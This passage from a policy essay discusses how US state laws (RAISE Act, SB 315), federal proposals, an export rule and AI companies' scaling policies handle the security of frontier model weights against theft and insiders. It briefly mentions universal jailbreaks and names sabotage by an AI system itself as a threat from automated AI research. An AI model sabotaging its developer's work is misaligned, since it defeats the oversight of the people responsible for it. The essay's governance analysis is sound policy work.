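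New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. An early print of the bill on the New York State Senate's website required a written protocol with reasonable protections against "sophisticated actors", a yearly independent audit, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. The version that both chambers passed in June 2025 still made theft of weights reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of greater risk, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

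Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that she signed the amending law on March 27, 2026, and that the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendments replaced most of New York's text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act has neither the audits nor the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, so New York lacks both of the obvious ways for outsiders to learn about bad security at a company.

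The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on weights word for word. But it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. A regulator could cite this wording to reject a vague description. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and failing to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

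New York's Act also creates a permanent office for these duties inside the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may write rules to implement the Act and may consider further reporting requirements, including for information about what happened after an incident. It could perhaps use such requirements to learn more about thefts, but the Act doesn't clearly let it set a minimum standard of security.

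One provision looks like a company licence. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the office. The statement describes the company, giving its names, addresses, contacts and owners. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more, which would help anyone carrying out the investor checks that RAND recommends at level 4. A publicly traded developer need only list owners of at least 50%.

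The office can also decide what other information the form must contain, and could conceivably ask who is responsible for insider threats. But the Act does not expressly give it the power a licensing authority would have to reject a statement because the company's security is poor. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

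### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois passed the third law, SB 315, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. It was the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The text of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same clause on weights as the other two states' laws, but the duty to publish a framework doesn't start until January 1, 2028. The requirement for a disclosure statement, which a company must renew every year, starts a year earlier.

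From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see the unredacted framework and anything else it reasonably needs, though the company may require the auditor to read the documents on site and take no copies. This partly solves the problem that SB 53 leaves open, because at least one outsider can compare what the company does with what it wrote.

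Although the law is about models, the audit covers the company's organisation and internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority over employees and contractors. An auditor who finds that the head of security can't stop a product team from copying weights to a new supplier would have to report it.

Illinois has auditors apply a weaker standard than SB 1047 did. They check whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks, which requires it to describe its practices and follow them, so a company that fully follows a poor plan could pass. The law also requires the audit firm to have used people with expertise in "the safety of frontier models", but it doesn't require expertise in network security or espionage. A firm could meet this requirement with experts who can judge whether a model helps people make weapons but don't know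 how to detect a planted employee.

The company must publish a redacted report and a summary within 30 days. As in New York, it can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for skipping the audit.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Starting to train a model above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Training a model above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
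| Security duty | Have reasonable protections before training | Publish practices and follow them | Publish practices in detail and follow them, from 2027 | Publish practices and follow them, from 2028 |
| Insiders | Not named; senior staff answer for employees and contractors | "Internal or external parties" | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Outside check | Yearly audit of the protections | None required | A state office, but no audit | Yearly audit against the company's own framework |
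| Reporting stolen weights | 72 hours, if the risk of catastrophe rises | 15 days, if someone is hurt | 72 hours, if someone is hurt | 72 hours, if someone is hurt |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the four texts mentions background checks, repeat vetting or an insider threat programme. None protects training techniques or chip designs as such, so none would have covered the documents that Linwei Ding took from Google. The American states chose to regulate what companies disclose and left the choice of security measures to the companies. Rules that start with a model can still address insider risk, as the EU code does by listing background checks and integrity tests.

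### Federal bills that come closer to approval

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models above 10²⁶ operations. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it released the model anyway. The bill requires developers to cooperate with the tests but doesn't make release depend on a good result, so it does not quite require approval.

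The bill contains almost nothing about theft or staff. Its tests would cover dangers such as loss of control or use of the model by foreign adversaries, but the developer would have no duty to protect its weights or vet the people who handle them. A model could complete the programme even if a hundred contractors were able to copy it.

The bill might even create another way to get at the weights, because the department could demand them from the developer for its tests. A government laboratory may well guard its copy better than the company does, but the company would still have a copy too.

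The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, went further in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill published in April 2024. A new federal agency would sort AI systems by how much concern they raise, and developers of the most worrying ones would need a permit. The agency could make a company wait to begin training until it met the agency's requirements, a power that no state office in New York or Illinois has. Whether the agency used that power to check physical security, account access and staff would depend on the rules it wrote and the experts it hired.

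Neither proposal has become law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Most recently, Stan reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models. The reach of that power would depend largely on the meaning of "unsafe". If the word covers the harm that a stolen copy could do, officials could examine the company that holds the model, but if it describes only how a model behaves, they could not block one because its weights were badly guarded.

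Federal action could also undo these state laws. President Trump has ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as possible prime targets. In its legislative framework, the administration also calls on Congress to override state laws on AI development. The clauses on weights would then disappear too, unless Congress wrote its own.

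Illinois anticipates a federal standard by letting a developer comply with a designated federal law instead of the state's if the federal law has equivalent provisions on incident reporting, audits and catastrophic risk. These conditions don't mention weights, so a federal law that didn't address weight theft could conceivably qualify.

### The export rule that turned to the operator

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless anyone could download them. There were exceptions for trusted companies and countries.

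This rule controlled an artefact, namely a file. The simplest way to run such a system is to examine each shipment. That works tolerably for machine tools but badly for data centres, where an operator keeps adding chips and moving models between sites. The danger there comes less from the delivery than from what happens to the equipment and files over the following years.

The rule therefore offered data-centre operators a general authorisation. An operator that qualified as a "validated end user" could equip sites abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, it had to limit where it put its computing power and meet conditions on its own security. One of the security conditions was FedRAMP High, the strictest set of controls that American agencies use for unclassified cloud services, which includes screening staff and training them to recognise insider threats.

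The officials who wrote the rule started with files and chips and ended up assessing companies. This was practical because the same guards, administrators and networks would protect everything the operator later installed. The authorisation also let operators expand faster in exchange for security that no single shipment would have justified. None of the state laws offers developers a comparable reward.

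The rule was limited because export law concerns what leaves the country. A developer that kept its weights on American servers did not need the authorisation, so it did not have to meet its conditions. A theft like Ding's, from inside an American office, was already illegal, but the rule would not have required the employer to make it harder.

No operator had to operate under the rule either. On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Those objections were mainly to the limits on chips and the ranking of countries, but the rescission also removed the security conditions. As a result, no one learned how strictly the department would have checked an operator's staff and networks, or whether it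 would have withdrawn the authorisation from a large company that fell short.

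## What happened when AI companies tied security to each model's capabilities?

AI companies began linking security to individual models before lawmakers did. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company tests what its models can do and must protect the weights better if a model proves dangerous enough. Google DeepMind and OpenAI adopted similar policies. Anthropic first applied its stronger security level in May 2025, but in February 2026 it replaced much of the scheme with regular reports on the company as a whole.

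### How a test result leads to better security

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to use the original design. It groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with one standard for guarding weights and another for preventing misuse. A model needs more protection once it crosses a capability threshold. When this version took effect, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, which is meant to stop most opportunistic attackers.

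| What the model can do | Security it needs |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| Substantially help a moderately funded state weapons programme | ASL-4 (expected) |
| Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher | ASL-3 |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4, meant to stop states |

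Anthropic runs its full tests on a model if a first check finds it notably more capable than the last one tested fully. A model meets that standard if its "effective compute", which combines the computing used in training with improvements in method, has risen fourfold, or if six months' worth of later improvements has built up. The company tests versions without safety training because a stolen copy might lack it too.

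Unless the company can show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed that threshold. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the decision and share it with the board.

If a model needs ASL-3 security that the company doesn't yet have, Anthropic may store the weights on a separate, isolated network that meets the standard. If that is impossible, it must delete them. Meanwhile, it may not train any model that is equally or more capable. A test of one model could therefore stop much of the company's work until its security improved, which is a stronger sanction than any in the American state laws. But Anthropic wrote the rule, judged whether it had complied, and could change it.

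### What ASL-3 required of the company

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and employees, except for some insiders. Anthropic excludes from the standard states that target it specifically, and about ten other groups with similar resources, because further tests should confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous.

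This reasoning bases the list of attackers on what the model can do. It works reasonably well for a model that helps amateurs make a known weapon, because a state can already make one. But it works less well if the thief wants the model for something else, such as hacking or AI research, or passes the weights on to people who couldn't have stolen them.

A model triggers the standard, but much of the resulting work is company-wide. Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security or closely related jobs. The standard also calls for independent audits, checks on suppliers' software and hardware, and monitoring of the company's systems. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3, including clearance levels for staff, an insider threat programme, fake weights to lure intruders, and searches of the premises for listening devices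 (Anthropic, 2026). It also planned to restrict access to training techniques, which the EU code's detailed measures for weights do not cover.

Anthropic published this list seven months before it activated ASL-3, so it started work without waiting for a test result. The improvements in its activation report include limits on outgoing data, control of the software on employees' devices, and two-person authorisation.

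In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had the higher level of protection, ASL-3, but the less capable Haiku 4.5 did not need it. Company-wide controls such as the limits on laptop software must have protected Haiku too, though Anthropic could still let more people copy Haiku's weights than Opus's.

### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's triggers

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. In the third version, from September 2025, the company recommended roughly level 2 for a model that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction. It recommended level 3 for a model that substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

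These triggers are easier than Anthropic's to compare with outside assessments because RAND describes what each level should stop. But RAND's level 2 does not cover insiders, so a model that could help build a biological weapon might meet Google DeepMind's recommendation without much protection against a disloyal employee. The company also recommended these levels for the whole industry, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did.

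OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two main capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development, which matters more for preventing theft. The framework describes security for High models in general terms, such as layered defences and controlled access. OpenAI had not yet specified the controls for Critical models, and it promised to halt further development until it had.

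Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and rates its hacking capabilities as Critical. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported that rating in December. In the same week, the press reported that outside reviewers had put OpenAI at or just below RAND's security level 3. A model can evidently reach its developer's highest capability tier while the developer's security is still far too weak to stop a determined state.

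Vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its promise. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and who is responsible for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

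SaferAI found that almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or specified the capability at which they would pause development. Without such a limit, a company that reaches a threshold can still argue that its existing security is good enough. However, SaferAI's scores rate written frameworks, so a company with a vague framework may still have excellent security. The scores also cover all the risks in a framework, so they are only indirect evidence about protection against theft.

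### Who is a "sophisticated insider"?

Even Anthropic's comparatively detailed policy was ambiguous about who had to be kept away from the weights. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic promises "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" but excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access to systems that process model ...", which a basic insider does not have.

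The definition classifies insiders by their access, regardless of skill. A careless engineer who works with the weights every day is "sophisticated", while a trained spy in the marketing department is "basic". Because the policy promised protection only against basic insiders, it excluded the employees who could steal the weights most easily.

Anthropic had widened this exclusion in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3. The previous version left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explained the change in the version history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons threat that called for ASL-3 involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, than through theft. It also thought that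 so few employees could steal the model that they did not affect the risk much. The threat from automated AI research mostly concerned sabotage by the AI itself.

The comparison with jailbreaks is sensible, since anyone on the internet can attempt a jailbreak. The argument that only a small number of employees pose a risk is weaker, because a single employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards.

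In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's weights run in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, two of which also develop competing frontier models. With approval from a senior executive at one of these companies, an espionage team could get physical access to the machines and probably extract the weights from their memory. Habryka cited an Anthropic paper on the measures needed to prevent this, and noted that most of them were not yet standard in data centres.

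Habryka did not expect such a theft soon. He gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think it worth attempting within a year. He also thought that Anthropic's security promises had been unrealistically ambitious. But he complained that the words in a policy should carry their ordinary meaning, and that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments without exception. He later told Habryka that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied too and agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He thought "insiders" could naturally include people at partner companies with authorised access, and pointed to a definition by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. He was mainly worried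 about individual terrorists and small groups, who would be unlikely to have a Microsoft executive helping them.

Habryka answered that, on this reading, the exclusion could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others had assumed 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. But what he meant differed from what the policy says, because many people can reach a machine that processes weights without having permission to access the weights. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access, and that even after asking around he didn't know why the footnote was worded differently.

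On his narrower reading, the exclusion no longer covers most data-centre staff, so Anthropic's promise would require it to be highly protected against them. Karnofsky's impression was that it was, though he said he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security.

The exchange also left open whether a thief could extract Claude's weights from a working server. One commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, can read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this claim. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. The level 5 standard notes a similar weakness in commercial AI chips. But nobody demonstrated such a theft, and Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

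Another commenter doubted that Anthropic could be well protected against organised criminals if the exclusion covers a large share of its technical staff. Such criminals commonly take over an employee's account, which would give them the access that the policy leaves out of scope.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, repeats the definition in a footnote without saying whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders.

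### Why Anthropic gave up the old scheme

The dispute also led Karnofsky to think, more broadly, that a policy as detailed as version 2.2 was unlikely to be a good idea, since a company can't know years ahead which measures will matter. Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, follows this view. Anthropic still uses the term ASL-3 for its existing protections and promises to maintain or improve them. For more capable models, it no longer defines levels with lists of controls, an approach it calls "overly rigid". Under version 3, a developer should instead make a strong argument that its security will stop the relevant attackers.

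Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. The old policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argued that if it stopped to improve its security while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace of AI development and the world might be less safe. When it announced the new version, Anthropic said the old policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards. But it had also hoped that governments would by now be helping to coordinate measures that one company could hardly achieve alone.

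This argument has some merit for theft. A thief who can easily steal an equally capable model from a rival gains little from stealing Anthropic's, so better security at one company may just redirect the attack. The argument is weaker for a company whose models are ahead of everyone else's, because a thief can't steal an equivalent elsewhere.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's level 4. It also recommends that developers be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use the company's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, central logs of AI development, and outside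 review of its reports. Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop state attackers, for a model that dramatically sped up AI progress.

Anthropic retains firmer commitments for two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong protections, it will match them, delaying development if necessary. Both depend on Anthropic's own assessment of its competitors, whose security it can't inspect.

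Anthropic now sets out its goals for security and other safety work in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". It says it will grade itself publicly against these goals, but that they are "not hard commitments". It also says it will try to avoid lowering a goal just because it can't meet it. In April 2026 it reported that it had launched its planned "moonshot" projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The launch of a research project is easy to verify, but it doesn't make any weights safer until the project produces something the company can use.

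The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the recommendations on insiders and level 4, but he was more critical after the August risk report. He describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments, agreed in advance, under which the company does Y if a model can do X. He now expects Anthropic and other companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar, especially when a model is about to trigger the rule in question.

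The insider exclusion shows why this criticism matters. Anthropic changed the rule in the month it first had to meet it. Its reasons may have been sincere, but a company that can change which attackers it must defend against at that point is under much less pressure to build the missing defences.

### What a report on the whole company can show

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It says the February report assesses "Anthropic's activities as a whole", including models that it runs only internally. The report describes the company's security once, in an appendix, and lists the models by category in an inventory. A document about a single product could easily leave out some of these entries, such as the special versions of Claude for national security work. These run on classified Amazon networks, where every user has a security clearance but Anthropic does not monitor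 what they do.

In the February report, Anthropic also gave a different reason for leaving out sophisticated insiders. In May 2025 it had said its models' capabilities did not warrant protection against them. Nine months later it wrote that stopping such insiders, or states with new hacking methods, would need security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". Readers can learn much more about how safe the weights are from the later statement, because in it Anthropic admits a limit of its own security rather than judging what its models can do.

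The gap mattered more by August, when Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its strongest model available to outside customers. According to Axios, the company wrote that it had no current plans to release Model 2 externally. In one test, models had to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them and Mythos 5 on 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

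At first, Anthropic used Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls, which thezvi praised. But the company's weight security was still at ASL-3, and he thought it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole the model. The old policy applied to stored models as well as released ones, so it would have covered Model 2. But the public would have been less likely to learn about the model, because Anthropic's system cards accompany releases. Under the current policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed, and the company itself decides what counts as significant.

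According to the August report, Anthropic expects theft to become a bigger problem because better models attract more capable attackers, and defences may not keep up. ai.rud.is highlights another reason, which is that stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its online services or to train a rival model on Claude's answers.

The reports disclose some failures, including the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, but outsiders can't check many of their security claims. The public version of the August report withholds caveats on six of its ten controls on the weights, without identifying which six. That may be necessary, but it means readers can't tell whether two-person approval, for example, has an important exception.

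Outside review could help, but the policy requires it only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions hide something important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can also ask for a review. It did not ask for one for the August report, and thezvi thought it should next time. Under the policy, reviewers should be experts on dangerous capabilities and misleading tests, which would not necessarily qualify them to judge an insider threat programme. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on how well they worked.

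Employees are another check, but openness with them conflicts with security. Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance an unredacted report. Since July 2026 it has promised this to at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. The company said that, as it grew, some details had become too sensitive to share so widely. The change reduces the number of people who can leak the weaknesses in its defences or notice if the report describes them wrongly.

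### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which produces the initial weights. Anthropic wanted the time to work on security and alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

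No capability test could have triggered this decision, because the model did not exist yet. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted it. The decision depended on whether the company was ready to train and hold a more powerful model. Version 2.2 could also have stopped pretraining, but only after an existing model had required ASL-3 security that the company lacked.

Six weeks is enough time to remove unnecessary permissions, improve monitoring or fix known weaknesses, but far too little to build a shielded data centre or obtain new chips. If the December press reports about the company's security are right, it is unlikely to reach level 4 by January.

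Amodei's essay describes other delays that did depend on particular models. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited the internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring and controls. It had also brought in evaluators from outside organisations, including the research group METR, and given them "employee-like access" to its models. Their independence may make the company's claims more credible, but an insider threat programme has to cover them too, because they have privileged access.

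Anthropic set the length of the pretraining delay and will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress. Amodei would like governments to have a role in such decisions and, according to Johnson, suggested that Congress could empower a federal centre to decide when a pause in training is warranted.

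## Which security duties can a model approval carry, and which can it not?

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules about models can't deal with some of the most serious security failures. For example, a developer might guard a powerful training technique so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, or fail to vet new staff and have an insider sabotage its critical systems. They write that rules about how a developer handles its models "will not address any such failure mode".

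Whether Ball and Ramakrishnan are right depends on what a rule about a model may require. A law could be triggered by a single model and still make demands of the whole company, for example by withholding approval until the company has vetted all its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such combinations are possible and call them a sensible intermediate step. Their objection therefore applies to rules whose requirements cover only the model. It is less clear how much a regulator can require as a condition of approving a model before it is in effect licensing the company.

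### The example company applies for approval

The company in the earlier example has four models: a product sold online, a stronger internal model, an old model weaker than those anyone can download, and a helpful-only copy of the product. Suppose a new law forbids the sale of any model above a certain level of ability until a regulator has tested it and inspected the servers that run it. The company applies for approval only for the product, because it doesn't sell the internal model or the helpful-only copy, and the old model is too weak to need approval.

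This simple law has six gaps. In the table, a rule counts as a model approval if it applies because of one model and ends with that model. It counts as a company licence if it applies regardless of which models the company holds, and the company can lose permission for all of them at once.

| Gap | Better drafting | What the improved rule is |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need no approval share systems with the product | Cover every system and person with a path to the product's weights | Model approval |
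| Exempt models open a path to the product | Exempt the old weights but not the server that holds them | Model approval |
| The check comes at release | Require permission before training | Model approval in form, mostly a check on the company |
| Several approvals repeat or contradict one control | Keep one security file for all applications | Mostly a company licence |
| Evidence goes out of date | Inspect the company continuously | Company licence |
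| Withdrawal leaves the weights in place | Require the company to guard or delete them after approval ends | A duty on whoever holds the weights |

### Models that never need approval

The regulator inspects the product's servers and finds nothing wrong. A thief then breaks into the cluster where researchers run the internal model, gets from there into the storage that all four models share, and copies the product's weights. The inspection missed this route because it didn't cover every system that gave access to those weights.

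The law could instead make approval depend on the security of every system and person with a path to the product's weights. This would cover the login system, the shared storage, the administrators and the researchers' cluster. It would still be a model approval, because the location of the product's weights would determine what the regulator may inspect. It would also give a company a reason to separate the product from its other systems, since the rule would then cover fewer systems.

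But a company could use the same separation to put its more capable internal model outside the condition, by moving that model to a network with no path to the product. The condition would not cover training techniques either. An engineer who copies chip designs, as Linwei Ding did at Google, may never use a system connected to the weights.

A regulator could cover both cases by refusing to approve anything until the company had an insider threat programme for its whole staff. Model approval doesn't rule this out, but the regulator would be using the product mainly as an occasion to make the demand. A court might also question how vetting chip designers relates to the safety of one chatbot, unless lawmakers had made that connection in the statute. A broad condition does have an advantage for protecting techniques, because it could cover how the company handles all its secrets without describing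 any of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law describing which algorithms need protection could itself reveal secrets.

The old model is easier to deal with because an approval law could exempt its weights, as the EU code does for models weaker than a downloadable one. The law could not exempt a neglected server that has a working password for the shared storage, because any machine that could reach the product would have to meet the product's security standard.

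It is harder to decide which models are harmless enough to exempt. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how models can improve without new training. One small model, Qwen3-4B, performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers found a better way to use extra computing on each answer. A model that was harmless when the regulator exempted it may therefore not stay harmless. The EU's comparison works better here than a fixed threshold would, because a method that improves the old model will probably also improve the stronger one that anyone can download.

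Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a problem that the comparison doesn't solve. A company might have a powerful model that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker one that does. Together they could be more dangerous than either alone, so a thief would want both. A regulator who assessed the weaker model by itself might exempt it. To avoid this mistake, the regulator has to know what else the company holds.

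### Weights that exist before the check

A thief can steal a model as soon as engineers save the first useful checkpoint, which may be months before release. The voluntary American framework does little to protect models during this period. Under the June order published in the Federal Register, developers can ask the government about models still under development, but officials get access only shortly before a wider release, when the weights are usually complete.

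Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and found no apparent governance of their use there. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) calls for safeguards on risky uses inside companies as well as on public releases.

*If it's not safe for the public*, a forum post by Brinton from November 2026, estimates that from late February to late September, Anthropic's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on an index of capabilities. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own AI research. If an approval law were also in place, the regulator would check a model before most internal use, but the company would still have the weights in storage while it trained and tested the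 model.

A better solution is to require permission before training begins, much as SB 1047 would have required security before training. With no model to test yet, the regulator can examine the planned size of the training run, the buildings, the network and the people who will have access. The permission covers only one run, so it is still formally a model approval, but most of the evidence is about the company, and much of it would be the same for the next run.

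The law would also have to define training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that companies alter and combine old models to make new ones, restart runs that fail, and use existing models to generate training data. They ask whether all this computing should count. OpenAI's o1-mini was better at coding than many frontier models, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A company might therefore turn an approved model into a much stronger one without starting a new training run as the law defined it. Lawmakers could require permission for further training too, but the company would then have to apply far more often.

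### Many approvals for one login system

The next year, the company applies for approval of the product's successor. The first approval required it to keep access logs for two years. A different official handles the second application and orders the company to delete the logs after one year to protect staff privacy. Both models use the same login system, so the company can't follow both orders. Even if the officials agreed, the company would have to prove the same things twice.

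Frequent updates make the repetition worse. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers change the weights of their models almost weekly. If every weekly change to each of the four models counted as a new model, the company would have to apply for approval 208 times a year. If small changes didn't count, somebody would have to decide when they added up to a new model. This decision matters little for protection against theft, because a small update doesn't change who can copy the weights.

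The regulator could let the company describe its shared controls once, in a security file that every application refers to. Any change to the file would apply to all the approvals. An application for a new model would add only the controls specific to that model, such as a lower limit on the number of people who may copy its weights. The EU code already lets companies refer back to earlier reports in a similar way.

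This would remove contradictions between one regulator's approvals, but it would work mostly as a company licence, because the company could not get approval for any model if the regulator rejected its security file. Conflicts between regulators would remain. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that American states will measure the same model's computing in different ways. States could also set incompatible requirements for a company's login system.

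### Evidence that goes out of date

Suppose the company has vetted all 1,000 of its employees when the regulator inspects it. Over the next year, 200 of them leave and 700 people join. The company now has 1,500 employees, 47% of whom arrived after the inspection. An administrator may also have given a contractor temporary access to the weights and forgotten to remove it. The regulator's tests of the model's abilities may still be fairly accurate because the model hasn't changed, but the findings about staff are out of date.

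*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat models that companies use in-house. It finds that checking compliance at only one point in time could let such models escape the intended oversight. A law could require the company to renew its approval each year and report major changes in between. This would help, but a problem could still go unnoticed for almost a year, and the company would decide which changes were major.

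ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from an American advocacy group, goes further by proposing a permanent team to examine each developer's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest American banks. Incident reports or whistleblower reports could lead to extra examinations. The scheme would cover companies that had trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Examiners would also review these companies' internal models.

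Continuous inspection solves the problem of outdated evidence, but it doesn't suit a system that approves models individually. Examiners would keep working between applications, and most of what they inspected would apply to every model. If they could also stop the company from operating, their permission would in effect be a company licence.

Continuous inspection also doesn't ensure that anyone checks whether the weights could be stolen. ARI's blueprint requires developers to address five kinds of risk: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and loss of control. The list doesn't include theft of the developer's own weights. The regulator could require better security as a safeguard against each of the five risks, but examiners could also cover the whole list without asking how many people can copy a model.

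### After the company loses its approval

Suppose a regulator discovers that a hundred contractors can copy a model's weights, and withdraws the model's approval. Customers lose the service that day, but the contractors can still copy the weights, and the company has less income to spend on security.

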